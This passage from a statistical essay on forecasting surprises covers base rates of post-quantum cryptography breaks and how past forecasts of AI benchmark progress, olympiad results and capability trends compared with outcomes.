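Of the 48 schemes that survived round one, the 36 that nobody broke account for 36 × 4.75 = 171 scheme-years. If the other 12 lasted half the period on average, they add about 29, for a total of about 200. A common prior that has little influence on the estimate adds half an imaginary event and no imaginary exposure. The rate is then 12.5 / 200, or 6.3% a year, with a 95% interval of 3.3% to 10.2%.

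That interval is too narrow, because the twelve breaks came from only seven attacks. One attack broke four schemes, two attacks broke two each, and the other four broke one each. The average broken scheme was in a group of 2.3 schemes broken by the same attack, since (4 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 12 ≈ 2.3. A rough correction is to divide both the events and the exposure by 2.3, which treats the data as a smaller number of independent cases. The estimate hardly changes, but the interval widens to about 2–13%.

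For the quieter period from 2021 to 2023, with two breaks in about 105 scheme-years, the same method gives a rate of 2.4% a year, with an interval of 0.4% to 6.1%. The top of that interval is about 15 times the bottom, and a forecaster who quotes only the 2.4% hides that uncertainty.

The uncertainty about the rate also affects predictions. The chance of at least one event in a future exposure t is

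1 − ((b + E) / (b + E + t))^(a + k).

Suppose ten such schemes remain in use for ten years, which is 100 scheme-years. The formula gives an 81% chance that at least one will fall. Treating the 2.4% as exact would give 91%, because it ignores the possibility that the true rate is much lower.

### When nothing has happened yet

None of the 33 breaks in the NIST competition came from a quantum attack, although the competition's purpose was to find schemes that resist quantum computers. The rule of succession therefore gives a 3% chance (1 in 35) that the next break will be a quantum one. When there are no events in n cases, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit of 3 / n for the true share, which here is 3 / 33, or 9%. If the true share were higher, there would be at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more events. The same rule works for time, so 100 years without an event would be unlikely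 if the rate were above 3% a year.

These figures assume that each break was a real opportunity to find a quantum attack, which Bernstein gives a reason to doubt. Under NIST's rules, an attacker could break a scheme with fewer than about 2¹²⁸ ordinary operations or fewer than about 2⁶⁴ quantum ones. For almost every scheme, the best known attacks were closer to the ordinary target, so researchers had little reason to work on quantum attacks. If they had seriously looked for a quantum attack in only three of the 33 cases, the rule would give 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 35.

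When there are few or no real events, the estimate depends heavily on the imaginary events. Suppose a forecaster starts from the 0.1% a year rate that AI Impacts found for large jumps in a technology's record. Both of the following choices have that average.

| Starting point | After 100 years without a jump | After 100 years with one jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 jump in 1,000 years | 0.09% | 0.18% |
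| 0.1 jumps in 100 years | 0.05% | 0.55% |

The smaller imaginary record lets the forecaster learn faster from the trend at hand. It suits someone who thinks some technologies are much more prone to jumps than others, so that one jump suggests more to come. A published estimate should include the imaginary exposure as well as the average.

### Years or attempts

Large jumps also made up 1.4% of the new records in AI Impacts' trends. If a technology sets twelve records a year and each has a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the yearly chance is

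1 − 0.986¹² = 16%.

Counting by years gives 0.1%. Over a decade the two methods give 82% and 1%.

The two rates agree for a technology that sets a new record about every 14 years, because 0.1% per year divided by 1.4% per record is about 0.07 records a year. For a technology that sets records much more often, the forecaster is extrapolating, and the answer depends on whether they use the rate per year or the rate per record.

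Counting attempts makes sense if each one is a separate chance to find something new. Müller and Bednorz found the first copper-oxide superconductor by testing one compound after another, and a laboratory that tests twice as many compounds in a year plausibly has twice the chance of a surprise. Counting years makes more sense if jumps depend on something that more attempts would not bring about sooner, such as a war, a large budget or a discovery in another field.

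Twelve records a year are rarely twelve separate chances, though, because several may be small refinements of one idea. If they come from two ideas, 1.4% per idea gives about 3% a year. Frequent records also tend to be small steps that rarely amount to a large jump. Applying 1.4% to every monthly record probably gives too high a figure, but 0.1% doesn't account for many more people trying.

The cryptography record has a similar problem. After round one, the schemes that NIST chose were broken at a rate of about 9% a year, and those it dropped at about 2%. One of Bernstein's explanations is that NIST preferred fast schemes, which tend to be less secure. Another is that its choice attracted attackers. If researchers spent about four times as much effort on each chosen scheme, the two groups would have the same failure rate per hour of work. Nobody has measured the effort, so we can't tell which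 explanation is right.

Exposure measured in hours of work may soon matter more than exposure measured in years. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years before Claude found the symmetry in 60 hours. When anyone can buy such a search for $100,000, there will be far more attempts per year than when a few dozen specialists choose their own targets. The hazard per year could therefore rise steeply even if the chance of success per attempt stays the same.

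### Combining classes that disagree

A forecaster who can't decide between 0.1% and 16% might use their average, 8%, or their geometric mean (the square root of their product), 1.2%. The right choice depends on why the figures differ.

One of the two descriptions of the world may be roughly right, but we don't know which, so the chance of a jump is the ordinary average of the probabilities they give, weighted by how likely each description is. A geometric mean would be reasonable if these were two people's rough estimates of the same quantity, each possibly off by some multiple. Someone who gives the per-record description only a 10% chance of being right should put the chance of a jump at 1.7%, nearly all of which comes from that description.

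The weights should change as results come in. Suppose the two descriptions start out equally likely, and the chance of ten years without a jump is 18% under the per-record description and 99% under the per-year description. After ten such years, the weight on the per-record description has fallen to 16%, and the estimated chance of a jump in the next year has fallen from 8% to 2.5%. A jump in the first year would instead have moved almost all the weight to the per-record description, because a jump was 156 times as likely under it.

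Combining old and new data about the same kind of event requires a different method, which is to weight the old data by its relevance. The schemes from 2019 to 2023 had 12 breaks in 200 scheme-years, and the nine signature candidates of 2026 had one break in 1.9 scheme-years. If both records are equally relevant, adding them gives 13 / 202, or 6.4% a year, so HAWK barely changes the older rate of 6%. But almost all the older scheme-years came before AI systems could do this kind of research. A forecaster who thinks each of them is worth a tenth of a new one should count them as 1.2 breaks in 20 scheme-years, which makes the combined rate 2.2 / 21.9, or 10% a year. Ignoring the old record gives 53% a year, based on a single break.

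The 1.9 scheme-years also end when HAWK fell, which makes the new rate too high. Ending the count at a striking event always creates this bias. It's better to fix the end date in advance, as Bernstein did when he used NIST's full list and one cut-off for every scheme.

The discount of one tenth is a judgement, and other people could defend a half or a hundredth. When the calculation is repeated, a half gives 6.9% and a hundredth gives 29%, so forecasters would disagree mostly about how far AI has changed code-breaking, and very little about the counts.

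### Can a true surprise have a probability?

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle objected to this approach. He argued that probabilities require a complete list of possible outcomes, and that a real surprise is something nobody thought to list. Many important decisions are also made only once and change the conditions for later ones, so there is no series of similar trials. James Derbyshire, who studies scenario planning, has drawn on Shackle's work to argue for an alternative to probability for thinking about the future.

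Shackle proposed asking how surprised we would be if something happened. This *potential surprise* runs from zero, for anything that seems perfectly possible, up to a maximum for what seems impossible. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a person who thinks of a new possibility must take some probability away from the others. Potential surprise has no fixed total, so ten rival outcomes can all have a value of zero, and adding an eleventh doesn't require changing the others.

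The objection is right that nobody can sensibly give a probability to a specific discovery, such as the symmetry in HAWK, before anyone has looked for it. But a forecaster doesn't need to describe the attack. The outcome "someone will publish an attack that makes this scheme easier to break than AES-128" covers every possible method, including those nobody has imagined, and Bernstein could count how often it happened.

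Potential surprise also has a drawback for planning against many risks at once. In Shackle's system, the potential surprise of "A or B" equals that of the less surprising of the two. If each of 48 schemes would surprise us equally by failing this year, the failure of at least one would surprise us just as much. But if each scheme has an independent 6% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 95%. A standards body that relied on potential surprise could not tell that it should expect a failure and have a replacement ready.

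Shackle's point about decisions that change later conditions is harder to answer. After HAWK, designers may well use AI to attack their own schemes before submitting them, as Anthropic expects. Fewer weak schemes would then enter the next competition, but any that did would face stronger attackers. The old rate could therefore be too high or too low, and a wider interval covers this only if the forecaster guesses roughly how much conditions will change. The guess is still more useful as a number, because others can dispute it and later compare it with what happened.

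## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Since 2021, several groups have made numerical forecasts of how far AI would progress by a certain date, and many of those dates have passed. Most of these forecasts include probabilities or ranges, unlike the older technology forecasts.

### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. Between 60 and 70 people on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, predicted the best score that any system would achieve by 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, contains problems from school mathematics contests, and another, MMLU, contains exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The third tests whether systems can recognise actions in videos, and the fourth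 tests whether they can recognise images that someone has altered to fool them.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach about 52% in June 2025, and systems nearly reached that score three years early. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If misses were independent, a calibrated group would miss on two or more of four forecasts about 5% of the time. But language models produced both results, so a single mistake about them could explain both misses.

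Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter, and the average payout was only about $20 a question. Those conditions can't fully explain the miss, because Steinhardt also hired a respected forecasting group, paid it well and let it draw any distribution. That group gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026. Timing did exaggerate the miss, because researchers published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline, and one day's delay would have moved it into the second round.

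Some forecasters did much better in that round. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports best scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU by June 2023. Steinhardt had registered his forecasts in July 2022. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer and still forecast far too low a score on MMLU.

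Steinhardt had also predicted where the gains would come from. He named most of the sources but forgot that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. Two results are too few to rank the groups confidently, but they show that a surprise one year needn't be followed by another the next.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger test began in 2022, when 169 people answered 172 forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people selected for their strong records in forecasting tournaments. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who were more accurate on near-term questions had different views about long-term risks.

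By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four AI outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
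| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the probability of progress at least as great, or at least as early, as what happened, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The right benchmark for these averages is therefore about 50%, not 100%. Four independent figures from such a forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 times, and 24.6% or less about once in 25.

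But the four outcomes are far from independent, because language models achieved all of them and a general improvement in the models raises every score at once. The participants also made all four forecasts within a few months, with similar views of what the models could do. If the four outcomes were one event measured four times, the chances would be about 1 in 10 for the superforecasters and 1 in 4 for the experts, which is not very surprising. The true chances lie somewhere between these figures and those that assume independence.

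Steinhardt found a sign that the superforecasters shared a blind spot. In the first stage of the tournament, they were 95% sure that the top score on the MATH benchmark would be no higher than 55% in 2024. They had not anticipated Minerva, a language model that raised the record from 7% to 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. They later raised their forecasts, but systems had passed 55% by June 2023. The experts may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva in time.

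The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology when they forecast the 2024 cost of green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity) and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of green hydrogen | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
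| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The carbon forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. The AI results alone might suggest that experts are too cautious, but the climate results suggest that they are too optimistic.

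Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. It did not beat the trend rule, though it may have beaten the no-change rule.

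The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Predicting no change works very well for forecasting whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon this year, but it would have missed all four AI results. A rule can therefore have a good average score and still be wrong on all of the few questions where something unexpected happened.

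The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their views about long-term risks. Readers therefore can't yet use these scores to decide whose forecast for 2100 to trust.

### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

Domain experts gave only one of the four AI outcomes, the olympiad result, a probability below 10%. Other people gave that result very different probabilities.

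In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win IMO gold by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%, according to Christiano's record of the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit", meaning that someone who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of Christiano's (16 / 8 = 2). If none did, Christiano's views would get only about 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's (0.92 / 0.84).

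In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to a later comment on the post, Christiano confirmed the result. He had already backed away from the doubling of weight, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. Since both considered gold unlikely, the result is better evidence of how hard it was to predict than of which of them understands AI better.

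Christiano had also put a 4% chance on an AI solving the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Under the rule he set, the hardest was normally problem 6, but it was problem 3 if, for example, problem 3 was about combinatorics and problem 6 about algebra. That made it problem 3 in 2024, which Google's system did not solve, and problem 6 in 2025, which neither of the two gold-medal models solved. His forecast about medals was wrong, but this one, in which he had been more confident, held.

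One of the post's readers gave gold a 30% chance. Another found a play-money market on the question at 58% and bet it down to 40%. Some months later, the tournament's superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance. The gold medal result therefore overturned the expectations of some informed people and confirmed those of others.

Just before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI (2025), a group that studies trends in AI, gave a 70% chance of gold to AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that writes formal proofs. It gave a 60% chance that a general language model would solve at least three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would produce a clearly creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are normally the hardest of each day. A language model went on to solve five of the six problems. Solving five requires solving at least one of problems 3 and 6, so the forecast implied at most a 5% chance of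 this result.

The difficulty of the problems makes the IMO result less clearly an upward surprise. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. On a scale used by the coach of the American team, problem 3 rated 25 and problem 6 rated 50. In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest. Epoch was impressed instead by the models' reliability, since they had one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors.

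Taken literally, the 5% forecast was a miss. If it was about difficult problems, it held up, because problem 3 was much easier than usual. The medal is an inconsistent measure of AI because the gold cutoff depends on how well the human contestants do.

### A year of progress in 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025. Most of the 421 participants had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

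| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
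| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact. Results beat the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, but a calibrated group would see results beat its median on at least four of five about 19% of the time. The table doesn't include forecast ranges, so it can't establish that any of the misses was an overturned expectation.

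The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, with about as much of the error coming from an outdated starting figure as from underestimating growth. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. That accounts for a factor of 1.36. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4.

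The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. The median respondent put the chance of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, an outcome with a probability of about 12% under those forecasts if the increases were independent. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category from its framework.

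AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also describes the forecasts in the 2025 round as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The next round covers all of 2026.

### Forecasts for 2026

Some forecasts for the end of 2026 proved too low within months. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI specialists to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the experts' median forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

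According to a reader's comment on that article, the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. By Laplace's method, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 59%. The reader also said that earlier models together had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no AI had solved before. The forecast was still too low, but the jump from 14% to 33% amounts to about three problems.

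In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes this measure, and defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This was below both medians, so it does not yet count as a miss.

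Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is one forecaster's early review of her own predictions. By March, her January forecast for a similar METR measure looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She first decided that AI had proved her wrong, but found the evidence more ambiguous when she looked more closely.

Scoring forecasts before their end date overcounts upward surprises. A forecast for December can prove too low by March, but it can't be shown to be too high until December is over. A count made halfway through the year will therefore include upward misses and no downward ones, even if the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. For this reason, the 2026 results so far aren't enough to estimate how often forecasters are surprised.

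AI has also become better at forecasting. In a 2025 podcast, Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. *How well can large language models predict the future* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that superforecasters were modestly ahead of the best language models in October 2025. By July 2026 the two were statistically indistinguishable on the same test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting.

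In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate summer contest, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI entrants by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. But Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds that four of the professionals beat every individual AI.

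Cowen's estimate now looks much better than Silver's. But their disagreement can't be counted in a base rate of expert error, because their forecasts were incompatible and at least one had to be wrong. In a collection of such disagreements, at least half the forecasts would be wrong, however good the experts were.

### Progress that fell short

In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI tools. Machine-learning experts had forecast that the tools would cut working time by 38%, and economists had forecast 39%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Even after the trial, the programmers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

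The experts were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, but the trial doesn't show that AI generally slows programmers down. It covered a few programmers using early-2025 tools on large projects they already understood. METR's 2026 follow-up estimated that returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, although the range of uncertainty included a small slowdown. Many participants had stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR thought the estimate was unreliable and probably understated the benefit.

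In 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. They later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development expected within a year would take about 18 months. Progress was slower than in the scenario, but a scenario describes one possible path among many and doesn't imply that its writers thought slower progress unlikely.

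Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, did well on technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits it with anticipating chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of its predictions about politics and culture were wrong. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated public concern, so people who forecast AI's abilities well may be less good at predicting how society will respond.

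### When experts change their dates

Forecasts of when AI will match people at every kind of work can't be scored yet, so researchers can only record how the dates move. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, describes two large surveys of AI researchers, both associated with AI Impacts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

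The revision from 2060 to 2047 doesn't prove the earlier forecast wrong, since 2060 may still turn out to be closer. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The two 2023 dates are 69 years apart, although the descriptions respondents were given overlap a great deal, and rewording the same definition can move the date by 10 to 15 years.

Repeated revisions in the same direction can be a sign of bad calibration. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now, so a calibrated forecaster's next change should be unpredictable. One large change may reflect important news, but a long series of changes in one direction suggests that the forecaster reacts too little to each piece of news.

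Forecasters have revised their views in both directions. Sarma and colleagues note that individual forecasters sometimes move their dates later, and the median Metaculus date for a general AI system also moved later during 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest changed it by one level or less.

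In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). To count as AGI, AI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the superforecasters' median date at 2047.

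### The record and the rates it supports

| Forecast | Probability or central estimate | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3%, outside the 90% range | Upward |
| Hypermind: MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5%, outside the 90% range | Upward |
| Hypermind: altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6%, inside the range | Downward |
| Superforecasters: three benchmark scores | 7–20% chance | Happened | Upward |
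| Domain experts: the same scores | 21–44% chance | Happened | Upward |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened | Upward |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky: olympiad gold | 8% and at least 16% | Happened | Upward |
| Christiano: hardest olympiad problem | 4% | Didn't happen | Expectation held |
| Green hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram | $7.50 | Downward |
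| Carbon captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | Downward |
| AI Digest: FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Expectation held |
| AI Digest: Cybench, 2025 | 62% | 82% | Upward |
| AI Digest: SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Downward |
| AI Digest: AI company revenue, 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Upward |
| AI Digest: public concern, 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Downward |
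| METR trial: effect of AI on working time | 38–39% less | 19% more | Downward |
| Expert panel: hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Upward, scored early |

AI beat the median forecast in 11 of the 13 results from Hypermind's first round, the tournament's four AI questions and the AI Digest's five benchmarks. If the results were independent and the median were equally likely to be too high or too low, 11 or more would beat it only about 1% of the time. But the results within each of these three groups are closely related, and all three groups would lean upward by chance about one time in eight. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that forecasters have been too cautious about benchmarks, though two of the results in the most recent group beat the median by less than 3%.

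A rate of overturned expectations is harder to estimate. If an expectation counts as overturned when forecasters gave the actual result a probability below 10%, three of the four AI results that the institute highlighted from the tournament overturned the superforecasters' expectations, and one overturned the domain experts'. Two of Hypermind's four first-round results fell outside a 90% range. These fractions come from very few independent events, and the tournament fractions leave out its other questions about AI progress.

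All these forecasts looked at most a few years ahead, and most concerned measures that researchers had already begun to track, so they can't show how often experts are wrong when they say that AI will never do something or that it will take decades. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and domain experts put it at 9%.

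## Whether AI performance has jumped ahead of its trend

An AI system's score can surprise forecasters and still follow the trend of earlier scores, so forecasters' errors don't show whether AI has progressed in jumps.

### Chess, image recognition and the ten-year threshold

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes very regular progress between 1984 and 2018. It uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the match drew worldwide attention because a machine had passed the best human, but there is no large jump in the ratings.

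The one notable irregularity is a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress. That year the association moved some programs to a computer with twice the clock speed and eight times the memory, and a stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program gained 120 points. The jump was also about 120 points bigger than in other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, so part of it came from the association's new computer.

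AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* covers ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling pictures. The best entry mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled 16.4%. The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 9.4 in the second, nearly four years' worth of improvement in one year, which puts AlexNet about three years early. The 
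study also gives four years if the trend is in the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is in one divided by the error rate. The researchers find these two scales more plausible, because going from 50% to 49% wrong should be easier than halving a 2% error rate. But all three figures are fragile because the earlier trend is based on a single year's improvement.

AlexNet led researchers across the field to adopt neural networks, but it didn't meet AI Impacts' threshold of a jump ten years ahead of the trend. That threshold is very high for a field this fast. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump multiplies it by about 140,000, taking AI from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 working years, so it makes more sense to measure jumps in AI in months.

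### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record with its score on 20 June 2024. On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI gives o1-mini 136.6, a gain of 6.6 points in 84 days. How far ahead of the trend that score came depends on which past rate of improvement the analyst uses.

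| Past rate, in points a year | Basis for the rate | Time 6.6 points would take | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | Best scores after April 2024 | 5.1 months | 2.4 |
| 8.3 | Best scores from December 2021 to April 2024 | 9.6 months | 6.8 |
| 6.4 | Models without reasoning, 2023 to early 2025 | 12.5 months | 9.7 |
| 3.0 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.6 months | 24 |

Nobody could have used the first rate in June 2024, because it comes mostly from models released later. The last rate follows AI Impacts' procedure of joining the first and last points, but it starts from GPT-4, which was far enough ahead of its rivals to lead the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI. The middle two rates are more reasonable and put o1-mini roughly seven to ten months early. The model's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range from 133.0 to 138.0, so at 8.3 points a year it could have been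 anywhere from 1.5 to 9 months early.

OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December. The index had gained 12.7 points in six months, which put it about a year ahead of the 8.3-point trend. o1's score was also above Epoch's 90% range for new non-reasoning records. The September score had been inside that range, so the break became clear only with the December release.

Progress then continued at a faster rate. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the rate rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. The two-line fit beat a single line in 80–90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. Epoch did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve in that analysis.

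Reasoning models may have caused the change even though they arrived five months after the April 2024 bend. A fit that forces two lines to meet can't include a sudden step, so it may put the bend too early to make up for one. Epoch's newer analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. It then rises by 14 points a year. Extended backwards, the lines cross in February 2024, close to the April bend.

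Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change on four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the index, METR's measure of task length and a collection of mathematics tests. The lines for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact shape of the trend remains uncertain.

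The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions. But Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change. The other three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up.

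Since 2025 the index has stayed close to its new trend. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists its score as 167, 17 points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier. At 15 points a year, that gain would have taken three weeks longer. Epoch's fitted line, which uses records only up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score was about six weeks ahead of that line but well inside the range.

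It is now hard to tell whether any single new leading model is ahead of the trend. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically holds it for about seven weeks. The trend rises by less than two points in seven weeks, while the 90% range for a leading model's score is often six points wide.

A more basic objection is that equal gains on the index may not be equal gains in ability. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. If points at the top of the index represent smaller gains in ability than points lower down, some of the acceleration comes from the scale. An uneven scale would explain a gentle curve more easily than a change concentrated in a few months.

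### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a single benchmark can rise much faster than the index. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how AI systems handle unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The April revision of the foundation's launch paper gives the best AI score as 0.5%. In July the foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test.

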